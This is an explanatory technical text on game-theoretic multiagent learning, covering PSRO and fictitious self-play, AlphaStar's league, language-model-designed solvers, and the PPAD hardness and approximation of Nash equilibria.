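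An equilibrium can give most agents zero probability, and a new agent then never learns to play against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore tried several solvers that guarantee every agent a minimum probability. One was projected replicator dynamics, which raises the probability of agents that earn more than the average. In Leduc poker, results were best when 40% of the probability was split equally among the agents to provide this minimum, so with ten agents each got at least 4%. α-Rank, a method for ranking agents, can also serve as a meta-solver.

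"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" presents evidence against simple self-play from a laser-tag game. Pairs of agents trained together, each treating the other as part of its surroundings. On one map, two agents that had trained together scored 30.44 points between them, but two agents from separate runs of the same experiment scored only 20.03, a loss of 34%. On a larger map the loss was 72%. Agents trained with a parallel version of PSRO lost only 5.5% on the first map and 15% on the larger one.

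### Fictitious self-play

Fictitious play needs best responses and an average of past play, and a program can learn both. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver used this in 2015 to develop fictitious self-play. A year later Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, built a version with two neural networks per player:

- The best-response network uses reinforcement learning to find good replies to how the opponents have played so far.
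- The average network learns to imitate the best-response network's past moves.

The method needs no payoff table and no list of old agents, because the average network holds the whole history. As in counterfactual regret minimization, though, the average must weight each past strategy by how often it reaches a decision. Suppose a player has used two strategies equally often. The first always reaches a certain decision and bets there, while the second reaches it a quarter of the time and checks. A player at that decision is four times as likely to be using the first strategy, so the average strategy bets with probability 80%, not 50%. A network that imitates a random sample of past moves learns this weighting automatically, because the first strategy supplies four times as many of the moves made there.

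The sample has to cover the whole history for the same reason. When Heinrich and Silver kept only the most recent moves, the method diverged.

Opponents should face the average strategy, but the average network can only learn from moves that the best-response network makes. As a compromise, each player uses the best-response network in 10% of games and the average network in the rest. In Leduc poker, where each player puts in one chip to start, this reduced exploitability, the average amount a best-responding opponent wins per hand, to 0.06 chips. In limit Texas hold'em, the method performed nearly as well as programs that relied on expert knowledge of poker.

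Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO with neural fictitious self-play on Leduc poker. PSRO improved faster at first, but neural fictitious self-play ended closer to equilibrium. They think this is because PSRO mixes only once, when it draws an agent before the hand, while the average network in neural fictitious self-play can mix at every decision. PSRO won more against weak fixed opponents.

### Which guarantees survive

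When double oracle stops, it has found an equilibrium of the full game. McAleer and colleagues prove an approximate version of this for XDO, their extensive-form double oracle. If every best response is within ε₁ of the best possible and the solution of the restricted game is within ε₂ of equilibrium, the final strategies form an (ε₁ + ε₂)-approximate equilibrium of the full game. The same reasoning works for PSRO, but errors in the payoff table add to the total. If every entry is off by at most δ, the payoffs of the current mix and of a deviation can each be wrong by δ, which adds up to 2δ. With errors of 0.02 in the responses, 0.01 in the solution and 0.01 in the payoffs, the result is a 0.05-approximate equilibrium.

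However, ε₁ is unknown for a trained neural network. If training ends without finding a better strategy, either none exists or the learner got stuck. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag*, which uses a trained network as the defence's oracle, therefore calls its result an "empirical equilibrium". Its algorithm stops when new strategies barely change the value of the restricted game.

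The bounds on the value of the game also become one-sided. If a trained opponent wins 0.1 against a mix, the mix loses at least 0.1 to the best opponent, but double oracle needs an upper bound on that loss. The limit on the number of rounds disappears too, because training can return an agent that is worse than those already on the list. Fictitious play is more robust to approximate best responses. David Leslie and Edmund Collins showed in 2006 that it still converges in two-player zero-sum games as long as the errors shrink to zero.

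### An equilibrium among the agents found so far

In the second round of double oracle on the running example, the lists contain only rock and paper, and both players choose paper. Suppose a learner now has to find the best response. It starts as a copy of paper and ends up playing scissors only 2% of the time. It gains 0.02 per game, which a researcher could easily dismiss as noise in the estimated payoffs. If the loop stops here, the duality gap is zero among the agents on the lists and 2 in the full game, because scissors would win 1 against either player.

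Some mixtures of the agents on the list also lose less to their best opponent than the list's own equilibrium does. Against 1/4 rock and 3/4 paper, paper and scissors each earn 1/4 and rock loses, so the best opponent wins only 1/4 per game instead of 1. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the smallest such loss the list's population exploitability. It is zero exactly when the agents on the list can be mixed into an equilibrium of the full game. Computing it requires best responses from the full game, so it takes more training.

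Zhang and colleagues proved that for any meta-solver that uses only the payoffs among listed agents, any starting strategy and any number N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N strategies per player in which the loop either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add all N strategies first. This holds even with exact best responses. The bigger-number game from the previous section is such a game for double oracle. Some of these games have an equilibrium that uses a single strategy, and a solver designed for the particular game would reach it in at most three rounds, but designing that solver requires knowing the full payoff table.

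### How many simulations each round needs

If each of n players has t agents, the empirical game has t^n profiles. Adding one agent per player increases this to (t + 1)^n, so the next round has to simulate (t + 1)^n − t^n new profiles. That is 2t + 1 for two players and 5t⁴ + 10t³ + 10t² + 5t + 1 for five.

| Agents per player before the round | New profiles, two players | New profiles, five players |
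| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 21 | 61,051 |
| 20 | 41 | 884,101 |
| 50 | 101 | 32,525,251 |

At 2,500 games per profile, going from ten agents per player to eleven takes 52,500 games with two players and about 153 million with five. If all five players have the same role and share one list, only the combination of agents matters, not who plays which, and the round needs 1,001 new profiles instead of 61,051. The number of new profiles still grows with the fourth power of the number of agents on the list.

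Lanctot and colleagues' parallel version of PSRO does not use the table. It fixes the number of agents per player, K, in advance and trains them all at once. Each training process keeps running estimates of how well the agents in its own mix are doing. Storage for n players is then of order n²K² instead of K^n, or about 2,500 numbers instead of 100,000 for five players with ten agents each. But each process works with slightly outdated copies of the other agents.

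Adding players also makes it harder to find an equilibrium and to choose among equilibria. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) extends PSRO to many-player general-sum games by having the meta-solver compute a correlated equilibrium.

### AlphaStar's league

The best-known early use of these ideas was AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that in 2019 reached Grandmaster level, the top rank of human players, in StarCraft II. It trained a "league" of agents against one another. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the three types of agent in it:

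- Main agents trained against themselves and all earlier versions of agents in the league.
- Main exploiters trained only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters trained against all earlier agents.

The exploiters deal with the problem in the rock-and-paper example by looking for agents outside the current set that beat it, which the main agents then have to learn to answer. Researchers disagree about which family the league belongs to. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, count it as a success for PSRO, while Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, list it among the variants of fictitious play.

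### Is the extra machinery worth it?

Rudolph and colleagues tested whether PSRO and its relatives are better than a simpler method, policy gradient training in self-play. This method raises the probability of moves that earned more, limits the size of each change and rewards some randomness. Without the right settings, such methods tend to cycle, and many researchers had dismissed them for games with hidden information.

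The comparison used five two-player games with hidden information, including liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million information states, but the researchers wrote software that computes exact best responses in under two minutes. They tried seven algorithms with 50 settings each, ran each setting three times on every game, and then ran each algorithm's five best settings ten more times, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

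No algorithm based on fictitious play, double oracle or counterfactual regret minimization beat the policy gradient methods. PSRO did badly in three of the games, and in a fourth it found equilibria in only some runs. Neural fictitious self-play came close in a few cases but usually did worse.

This is strong evidence against the original PSRO on a small training budget, but not against the whole PSRO family. Rudolph and colleagues tested none of the many later variants, and early experiments suggested that all the algorithms were still improving after 10 million steps. Short runs particularly disadvantage PSRO because it trains a new agent every round.

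Global PSRO, a later variant by Zhang and colleagues, trains responses to several mixes each round, one from an ordinary meta-solver and the rest drawn at random. It then estimates the population exploitability that would result from adding each response, and keeps the response with the lowest estimate. A single neural network, which takes the opponent's mix as an input, plays all the responses, so the extra candidates take less computation than separate training runs would. The method also adds the opponent it trained to test the population with the lowest estimate.

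The comparison used 13-card Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes, with 153.6 million steps of play for each method.

| Method | Estimated population exploitability |
| --- | --- |
| Global PSRO | 0.046 |
| PSRO with α-Rank | 0.178 |
| PSRO with the least exploitable mix on the list (Anytime PSRO) | 0.191 |
| PSRO with the restricted equilibrium | 0.193 |
| PSRO with equal weights | 0.230 |
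| PSRO with projected replicator dynamics | 0.366 |

The best of the other methods, which also shares one network among its agents, reached 0.132. These exploitabilities are averages over four runs and are estimated using trained opponents. In Kuhn poker, a tiny game, the restricted equilibrium matched or slightly beat Global PSRO. The study doesn't include plain policy gradient self-play, so it doesn't answer Rudolph and colleagues' challenge.

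### Language models in the loop

In this loop, a language model can design the meta-solver, write the agents or play the game itself. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tried the first using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. The search started from a solver that weights all agents equally, and scored each candidate on exploitability in four small games after 100 rounds of PSRO. Best responses and payoffs were exact, so noisy training could not cause differences between solvers.

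The resulting solver was complicated, and when Li and colleagues removed its parts one at a time, they found that some made no difference or hurt performance on new games. Their simplified version subtracts the average payoff of the listed agents from each agent's payoff, then updates the mix with the same rule that counterfactual regret minimization uses at each information set. On new games, its exploitability was typically about 13% lower than the complicated solver's. Compared with existing solvers, both ranked in the top three on all 18 games and reached the lowest exploitability on 12. But these results came from a single run of AlphaEvolve on games with fewer than 350,000 information states, and there is no proof that either solver converges.

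Hennes and colleagues instead had the language model write the best responses. In each round, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received the rules of the game and either the source code or a description of the opponents in the current equilibrium, and wrote a program to beat them. In one version, it could revise a losing program up to ten times. In another, AlphaEvolve searched for a better program. The resulting agents are readable code, so they are easier to inspect than neural networks.

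They ran 20 rounds on rock-paper-scissors repeated 1,000 times, with ordinary payoffs. They then tested the final mixes against 43 programs, most of them from past competitions. The scores are wins minus losses, averaged over five runs for the PSRO methods.

| Method | Average score | Loss to the worst opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written code, up to ten revisions | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Written code, AlphaEvolve search | 50.5 | 25.2 |
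| Written code, no revisions | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| Language model playing directly | 193.2 | 67.2 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 |

Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, played directly by predicting the opponent's next throw from the history and choosing whatever beats it. It had the highest average but lost more to its worst opponent than the two versions that improved their code. The AlphaEvolve version's low average makes sense, because weak opponents drop out of the equilibrium and the search isn't rewarded for beating them.

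The last column covers only the 43 test programs, so a stronger opponent outside that set could win more. Choosing every throw uniformly at random is an exact equilibrium, yet it would score about zero in both columns. A high average therefore measures skill at exploiting weak opponents, which is not PSRO's goal when its meta-solver computes an equilibrium.

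## Why are general-sum games and three-player games harder?

PSRO can run on any game, but a meta-solver that returns a Nash equilibrium has to compute one for the agents' payoff table in every round. In two-player zero-sum games, a linear program does this. For general-sum games, or games with three or more players, no known algorithm always finds an equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the table, and complexity theorists have good reasons to doubt that one exists.

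### The product that no longer cancels

Let B be the table of payoffs to the column player, as A is for the row player. The most that the row player could earn against y is u, the largest entry of Ay, and the most that the column player could earn against x is v, the largest entry of Bᵀx. What the two players could gain by switching adds up to

u + v − xᵀ(A + B)y.

This sum is zero exactly at an equilibrium.

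In a zero-sum game B = −A, so the product xᵀ(A + B)y is zero and only the duality gap remains. One term of the gap depends only on x and the other only on y, so each player has a separate linear program. In a general-sum game, the product usually remains and contains terms xᵢyⱼ that multiply two unknown probabilities, so the best x depends on y and vice versa.

The solutions also lie differently. Halfway between two solutions of a linear program there is always another solution. In the restaurant game, let p and q be the probabilities that Alice and Bob choose Italian. The sum is

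max(2q, 1 − q) + max(p, 2 − 2p) − 3(pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

It is zero at p = q = 1 and at p = q = 0, but at the midpoint, p = q = 1/2, it is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5.

A two-player equilibrium is easy to compute once we know which strategies each player uses. All the strategies a player uses must earn the same payoff, and the others can earn no more. These conditions are linear in the opponent's probabilities. The hard part is finding which strategies are used. With 20 strategies per player, there are about 1.1 × 10^12 possible pairs of strategy sets, and with 40 per player there are about a trillion times as many. With three players, even knowing the right sets leaves polynomial equations to solve instead of linear ones, like those behind the irrational solution of Nash's poker game.

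### Which equilibrium?

The restaurant game has three equilibria, and Alice and Bob disagree about which is best. Choosing an equilibrium can still be hard when the players agree on the best one, as in the stag hunt, where two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
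| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In one equilibrium both hunters hunt stag, in another both hunt hare, and in a third each hunts stag with probability 3/4 and has an expected payoff of 3. Both prefer the first, but hunting stag is better than hunting hare only if the other hunter is more than 75% likely to hunt stag. If one hunter plays the first equilibrium and the other plays the second, the one hunting stag gets nothing.

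In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten built a theory of equilibrium selection around two criteria that conflict here. Payoff dominance picks the equilibrium that is better for everyone, which is stag. Risk dominance picks the safer one. In a symmetric game like this, that means both players choose the best response to an opponent who tosses a coin. Against that opponent, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 3, so risk dominance picks hare. Their theory gave payoff dominance priority, but Harsanyi later proposed a version that relies on risk dominance.

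When a game has several equilibria, an algorithm that returns only one may return an arbitrary one. In the stag hunt, if both hunters start with stag, fictitious play stays there. If one starts with stag and the other with hare, both hunt hare from the third round on. Finding a good equilibrium is harder than finding just any equilibrium. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives each player at least a stated payoff. This problem doesn't arise in two-player zero-sum games, because each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium.

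### A third player with nothing to choose

Suppose we add a third player to the stag hunt who has only one strategy and who receives minus the sum of the hunters' payoffs: −8 if both hunt stag, −6 if both hunt hare, and −3 otherwise. The game is now zero-sum. The new player has no other strategy to switch to, and the hunters' payoffs are unchanged, so the game has the same three equilibria as before.

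Any n-player general-sum game can be turned into an (n + 1)-player zero-sum game with the same equilibria by adding a player who makes no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the others' payoffs. If each original player has s strategies, the payoff table grows only from n · s^n numbers to (n + 1) · s^n. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used this construction in 1944 to extend their theory of zero-sum games to general-sum games. It implies that a fast method for three-player zero-sum games would also be a fast method for every two-player general-sum game, so the zero-sum condition alone does not make games with three or more players easy to solve.

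Extra structure can still make equilibria easier to compute, as in the zero-sum polymatrix games that Cai and colleagues studied. The game with the dummy player isn't one of these. In a polymatrix game, the third player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from separate games with the first and second players, so the four payoffs would have to satisfy (−8) + (−6) = (−3) + (−3), but the left side is −14 and the right side is −6.

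### Why NP-hardness is the wrong test

Problems are usually shown to be intractable by proving them NP-hard, but this is very unlikely to work for finding some equilibrium, because an equilibrium always exists. Suppose there were an efficient way to turn any logical formula into a two-player game, and any equilibrium of that game into either a satisfying assignment or the correct answer that there is none. Then every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, because anyone could check an equilibrium of its game by computing best responses. Complexity theorists doubt that all unsatisfiable formulas have short proofs. *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that if any search problem whose solutions always exist and are easy to check were NP-hard, NP would equal co-NP. The argument doesn't apply to Gilboa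 and Zemel's problem, because an equilibrium with high payoffs may not exist.

Theorists therefore sort such search problems by the reason why a solution must exist.

### Following a line to its end

In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD, for "polynomial parity argument, directed version", a class of problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist by a parity argument. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, calls the class's central problem End-of-a-Line. The nodes are all strings of m bits. One circuit computes a proposed successor of each node, and another computes a proposed predecessor. An arrow runs from node u to node v if the first circuit gives v as the successor of u and the second gives u as the predecessor of v. Every node then has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so each node is on a line, on a closed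 loop or isolated. The string of m zeros has an arrow out and none in, so it is an end of a line. The task is to find any other end of a line.

With three bits there are eight nodes. Suppose the arrows are 000 → 101 → 011 → 110, a loop between 001 and 100, and 010 → 111. The known end is 000, and 110, 010 and 111 are all correct answers. At least one correct answer always exists, because every line has two ends. But with 100 bits a line can have 2^100 nodes, and following it at a billion steps per second would take about 4 × 10^13 years, even though the two circuits may fit on a page.

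PPAD consists of the search problems that reduce to this one in polynomial time. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is in PPAD because of an algorithm that Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published in 1964. At an equilibrium, every strategy is either unused or a best response. The algorithm drops this condition for one chosen strategy and moves through the mixes at which all the others satisfy it.

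In the stag hunt, let the row player's stag be the exception and start with both players on hare. The row player shifts probability towards stag, although it gives a lower payoff, until the column player is indifferent, which happens at 3/4. The column player then shifts towards stag until the row player is indifferent, also at 3/4. Stag is now a best response for the row player, so it no longer breaks the rule and the line ends at the mixed equilibrium. A second line joins the both-stag equilibrium to an artificial starting point at which neither player plays anything. The two lines have four ends, three of which are equilibria. Two-player games have an odd number of equilibria, apart from degenerate cases, because the ends come in pairs and one of them is the artificial point. Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel showed in 2004 that the lines can be exponentially long.

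### From four players to two

So finding an equilibrium is no harder than End-of-a-Line. The proof that it is no easier came in 2005 and 2006. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that the problem is PPAD-complete, meaning among the hardest in PPAD, for games with four players. Within months the number was down to three. Two players looked like a possible exception, since their equilibria are fractions and the Lemke–Howson algorithm handles them well in practice, but Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that case complete too. With Shang-Hua Teng they extended the result to ε-approximate equilibria where ε shrinks like a fixed power of 1/s. (Larger errors are easier: Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, guarantee an ε of about 0.31 in polynomial time.)

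For a fixed number of players, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is equally hard with two players or ten, up to polynomial factors in the size of the table. A third player does make it harder to find mixes *close to* an exact equilibrium, as opposed to mixes with a small ε. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis showed that with three players this problem is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots, which is not known to be in NP.

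### How a game can encode a line

The completeness proofs turn the line into a continuous function f, then turn f into a game. Rubinstein describes this game with two players. Alice picks a point x and wants it close to Bob's point y, while Bob wants y close to f(x). Both are satisfied only at a fixed point of f, where x = y = f(x).

The construction of f divides a cube into tiny cells and runs the lines through them. The function moves points of the cube slightly. Far from the lines, all points move in the same default direction, and near a line they move along it. In between, the directions blend. They cancel only at the ends of lines, so a fixed point of f identifies an end. The construction places the known end at the edge of the cube, where it causes no fixed point.

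The next step is to build a game that computes f, using probabilities to represent numbers. Let players X and Y each choose 0 or 1, and let x and y be their probabilities of choosing 1. A referee, W, also chooses 0 or 1, and its expected payoff is x for choosing 1 and y for choosing 0. Y earns 1 for matching W's choice.

- If x were larger than y, W would choose 1 and Y would copy it, so y would be 1, and x can't be larger than that.
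- If x were smaller than y, W would choose 0 and Y would copy it, so y would be 0, and x can't be smaller than that.

So y = x at every equilibrium. If W's expected payoff for choosing 1 is x/2, then y = x/2 at equilibrium, and if it is the sum of two players' probabilities, y is that sum, capped at 1. Similar groups of players subtract and compare probabilities. Comparison is unreliable when the two numbers are nearly equal, so Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou computed f at many nearby points and averaged the results. A final copying group sets the input of f equal to its output, so every equilibrium of the whole game contains a fixed point of f.

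The many players in this game form two groups. The payoffs of players like X and Y depend on what the referees do, and the referees' payoffs depend on what players like X and Y do. Alice can therefore play for one group and Bob for the other. Each of Alice's strategies names one player in her group and one of that player's two choices, so a group of 1,000 players gives her 2,000 strategies. With only these payoffs, she would always name the player who earns the most. The construction therefore adds a side game with much larger stakes, which Bob wins if he names the same position on his list of players as Alice names on hers. This makes both of them spread their probability almost evenly over their lists.

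### Evidence that PPAD is hard

PPAD-completeness shows only that a fast algorithm for finding equilibria in two-player general-sum games would give fast algorithms for every problem in PPAD. Nobody has proved that PPAD contains a hard problem. Such a proof would also show that P does not equal NP, because if P equals NP, every search problem with easily checked solutions has a fast algorithm. P versus NP was still open in December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026).

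Rubinstein notes that algorithms that only run the two circuits, without looking inside them, provably need exponential time. This is one kind of evidence, and it means that a fast algorithm would have to exploit the way the circuits work.

Another kind comes from cryptography, in theorems of the form "if PPAD is easy, this code is breakable". They start from a long calculation that repeatedly squares a number and keeps the remainder on division by a large N. With N = 77 and a start of 2, the sequence begins 2, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4. Anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can jump ahead, because they can work out that only the exponent's remainder on division by 60 matters. After ten squarings the exponent is 2^10 = 1,024, which reduces to 4, so the result is 2^4 = 16. Without the factors of a large N, nobody knows a faster way than to do all the squarings.

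Each state of the calculation becomes a node, and the last state is the end of the line. Two things can go wrong:

1. The line has to run backwards as well, and undoing a squaring is hard. Each node therefore also stores a few earlier states, chosen so that a circuit can recompute and erase the others.
2. False states could form lines of their own with easily found ends. Each state therefore carries a short proof that it is correct, and nodes with invalid proofs stand alone. It must also be hard to find a second valid proof of the same state.

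*PPAD is as Hard as LWE and Iterated Squaring* (Bitansky, Choudhuri and colleagues) starts from a proof method of Krzysztof Pietrzak's. To show that T squarings lead from g to h, the prover supplies the midpoint μ, which splits the claim into two: that T/2 squarings lead from g to μ, and that T/2 more lead from μ to h. The verifier picks a random r, and both parties combine the two claims into one, that T/2 squarings lead from g^r · μ to μ^r · h. Forty rounds reduce a claim about 2^40 squarings, roughly a trillion, to a claim about one. A hash function then replaces the verifier's random choices, so the prover can produce the proof without interacting with the verifier.

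The assumptions behind these theorems have become more standard. The table follows the survey in Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026), *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*.

| Year | PPAD is hard if these are |
| --- | --- |
| 2015 | Unscrambling programs protected by "indistinguishability obfuscation" |
| 2021 | Learning with errors, even for slightly subexponential algorithms |
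| 2022 | Learning with errors and repeated squaring |
| 2025 | Learning with errors, and certain polynomial-time functions with limited memory |
| 2026 | Short integer solution, with a further assumption about a search problem |

Learning with errors (LWE) means recovering a secret from many linear equations, each slightly wrong. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on this being hard. Bitansky and colleagues (2022) proved that a fast algorithm for PPAD would break either LWE or repeated squaring. *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness* (Chen, Freitag and colleagues, 2025) uses the assumed hardness of LWE to show that PPAD is hard. Arka Rai Choudhuri's 2026 result doesn't rely on public-key encryption. The short integer solution problem is to find small whole numbers, not all zero, that solve a random system of equations modulo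 some number. *Beyond LWE* (2026) recounts Miklós Ajtai's 1996 proof that solving random cases of this problem is at least as hard as approximating certain lattice problems in the worst case.

Repeated squaring is no evidence against a fast *quantum* algorithm for PPAD, because a quantum computer could factor N. This is why lattice problems matter here. In 2026 Daniel Simon claimed a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems too. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that by mid-August Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had proved that no repair to the analysis could make the algorithm work.

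Rosen, Segev and Shahaf (2016) asked in *Can PPAD Hardness be Based on Standard Cryptographic Assumptions?* whether PPAD hardness can be based on something as basic as one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. That is still open. In November 2026 Fleming and colleagues came close by proving, without unproved assumptions, that PPAD is hard on average in the random oracle model, where every program can look up values of one shared random function. They use that function to build End-of-a-Line problems that algorithms making polynomially many lookups almost never solve. The earlier cryptographic results all relied on a narrower problem, with a single line and a counter that rises along it. Fleming and colleagues show that polynomially many lookups are enough to solve that problem if computing time between lookups is ignored, so the earlier approach could not have led to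 their theorem. Hardness in the model doesn't always carry over to real hash functions, which are programs that an attacker can read.

One older piece of evidence that PPAD is hard relies on an assumption that has since been refuted. In 2020 Yael Kalai, Omer Paneth and Lisa Yang derived the hardness of PPAD from a problem about bilinear groups together with the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH says that deciding whether a formula of a simple type, with v variables, can be satisfied takes time 2^(cv) for some constant c > 0. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH in October 2026 with algorithms whose exponent is of order v · log log v / √(log v), according to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026).

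Work on equilibria mostly uses a separate hypothesis, "ETH for PPAD", under which End-of-a-Line takes time exponential in the length of the circuits' description, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The October algorithms don't refute this hypothesis. Rewriting End-of-a-Line as a formula gives the same saving in the exponent, but that saving is smaller than the logarithmic factors the hypothesis already allows.

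All these hard cases are specially built. Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta proved in 2005 that if every payoff in a two-player game is an independent random number, there is an equilibrium in which each player uses at most two strategies, with probability approaching 1 as s grows. An algorithm can find such an equilibrium in polynomial time by trying every choice of one or two strategies for each player.

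## How closely can a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game be approximated?

The hardness results in the previous section cover exact equilibria and errors that shrink like a fixed power of 1/s, but not a fixed ε. With payoffs between 0 and 1, any pair of strategies is a 1-approximate equilibrium, because neither player can gain more than 1 by switching strategies. For two players, the best polynomial-time algorithm guarantees an ε of about 0.31. An older method reaches any fixed ε, but the exponent in its running time grows with log s, and there is good evidence that no method is much faster for small ε.

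### The exact method

The Lemke–Howson algorithm finds an exact equilibrium of any two-player game by exempting one strategy from the condition that each must be unused or a best response. It sets out from the artificial point at which neither player plays anything. At each later stop, exactly one strategy meets its condition twice over, because it is unused and a best response at the same time. One of those two facts is new, and the algorithm gives up the old one:

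- If the strategy has just become a best response, its player starts to use it.
- If its probability has just dropped to zero, it stays at zero, and the opponent's mix shifts so that the strategy is no longer a best response.

The algorithm stops when the strategy whose condition it dropped meets that condition again. In the restaurant game, suppose it drops the condition for Alice's Italian option. Alice starts playing Italian, which makes Italian a best response for Bob. Bob then starts playing it, which makes Italian a best response for Alice, so the algorithm stops with both at the Italian restaurant.

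Each step takes on the order of s² arithmetic operations, so the running time depends on the number of steps. In 2004, Savani and von Stengel constructed games on which the Lemke–Howson algorithm takes at least on the order of 1.43^s steps, whichever strategy it starts with. For s = 100, that is on the order of 10^15 steps. Other methods can solve these games easily, because their only equilibrium uses every strategy and one system of linear equations gives the probabilities. But Paul Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani later proved that computing any of the equilibria that the algorithm can reach is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including all of NP, so a fast method for finding those equilibria in general is very unlikely to exist.

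### A half in three steps

Constantinos Daskalakis, Aranyak Mehta and Papadimitriou found a three-step method for finding an approximate equilibrium. Let A and B be the payoff tables of the row and column players, with all payoffs between 0 and 1.

1. Take any row i.
2. Find the column player's best response j to row i.
3. Find the row player's best response k to column j.

The row player plays i and k with probability 1/2 each, and the column player plays j. This is always a 1/2-approximate equilibrium. The row player's best payoff against j is A_kj, and the mix earns (A_ij + A_kj)/2, so the row player could gain (A_kj − A_ij)/2, which is at most 1/2. The column player gains nothing by switching when the row player plays i, because j is a best response to i, and gains at most 1 when the row player plays k. The row player plays k half the time, so the column player's expected gain is also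 at most 1/2.

In the running example, the row player starts with rock. The column player's best response is paper, and the row player's best response to paper is scissors. The row player then mixes rock and scissors equally, and the column player plays paper. Each could gain 1 by switching, or 1/4 after rescaling, so this is a 1/4-approximate equilibrium.

The output uses only three strategies, and no method that uses so few can guarantee an error below 1/2. Tomás Feder, Hamid Nazerzadeh and Amin Saberi showed this in 2007 with random games. Suppose each player has a million strategies, a coin flip decides whether each entry of A is 0 or 1, and the column player receives 1 minus that entry. For any ten columns, a given row has a 1 in all of them with probability 1/1,024, so the chance that none of the million rows does is about e^(−977). There are fewer than 10^54 ways to choose ten columns,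 so almost certainly every set of ten has a row with a 1 in all of them. The same is true with the players' roles exchanged. If both players mix at most ten strategies, each could therefore earn 1 by switching. Their payoffs add up to 1, so one of them is earning at most 1/2 and could gain at least 1/2.

### From 0.5 to 0.31

Better guarantees therefore need mixes of many strategies, which linear programming can find. Hartwig Bosse, Jaroslaw Byrka and Evangelos Markakis started from a zero-sum game in which the row player maximises the difference between the two players' payoffs, so the payoff table is A − B. Let x and y be the row and column players' equilibrium mixes in this game. Let g be the larger of the two gains that the players could make by switching from these mixes in the original game, and suppose it is the row player's. If g is small enough, the algorithm outputs x and y. Otherwise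 the row player switches to r, the best response to y in the original game, and the column player plays y with probability 1 − p and b, the best response to r, with probability p.

- The row player's strategy r is the best one against y, so the row player can gain only when the column player plays b, and the gain is at most p.
- The column player can gain only when playing y. Switching from x to r raised the row player's payoff by g. It can't have raised the difference between the payoffs, since x was already a best response in the zero-sum game, so it raised the column player's payoff by at least g too. The column player thus earns at least g from y against r, and can gain at most (1 − p)(1 − g).

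If p takes that value, both bounds equal (1 − g)/(2 − g), which falls as g rises and equals g at (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. Using that number as the threshold guarantees an approximation of about 0.382 in both cases.

In the restaurant game, the method achieves its best possible result, an exact equilibrium. In the zero-sum game, each friend goes to their own favourite restaurant, so they eat apart. Either friend could gain by switching, so Alice switches to the Thai restaurant. Bob's best response is Thai, which he had already chosen, so mixing the two leaves his strategy unchanged.

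| Year | Guaranteed ε | Found by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | 0.75 | Kontogiannis, Panagopoulou and Spirakis |
| 2006 | 0.5 | Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou |
| 2007 | 0.382 | Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou |
| 2007 | 0.364 | Bosse, Byrka and Markakis |
| 2008 | 0.3393 | Tsaknakis and Spirakis |
| 2023 | 0.3333 | Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis |
| 2026 | 0.30954 | Li and Li |

(The last three are guarantees up to an extra error δ, which can be as small as the user likes. The running time is polynomial in 1/δ.)

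Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis's algorithm tries to minimise the most that either player could gain by switching strategy. It starts from any pair of mixes and repeatedly changes both, using a linear program to find the direction. If one player's mix is fixed, this maximum gain is a convex function of the other's, so a search over one mix can't get stuck at a point that isn't the minimum. The function need not be convex over both mixes together, so the descent can stop where no small change helps although the players could still gain a lot. The last linear program also yields a best-response mix for each player, and a second phase combines these with the stopping point to build a better pair.

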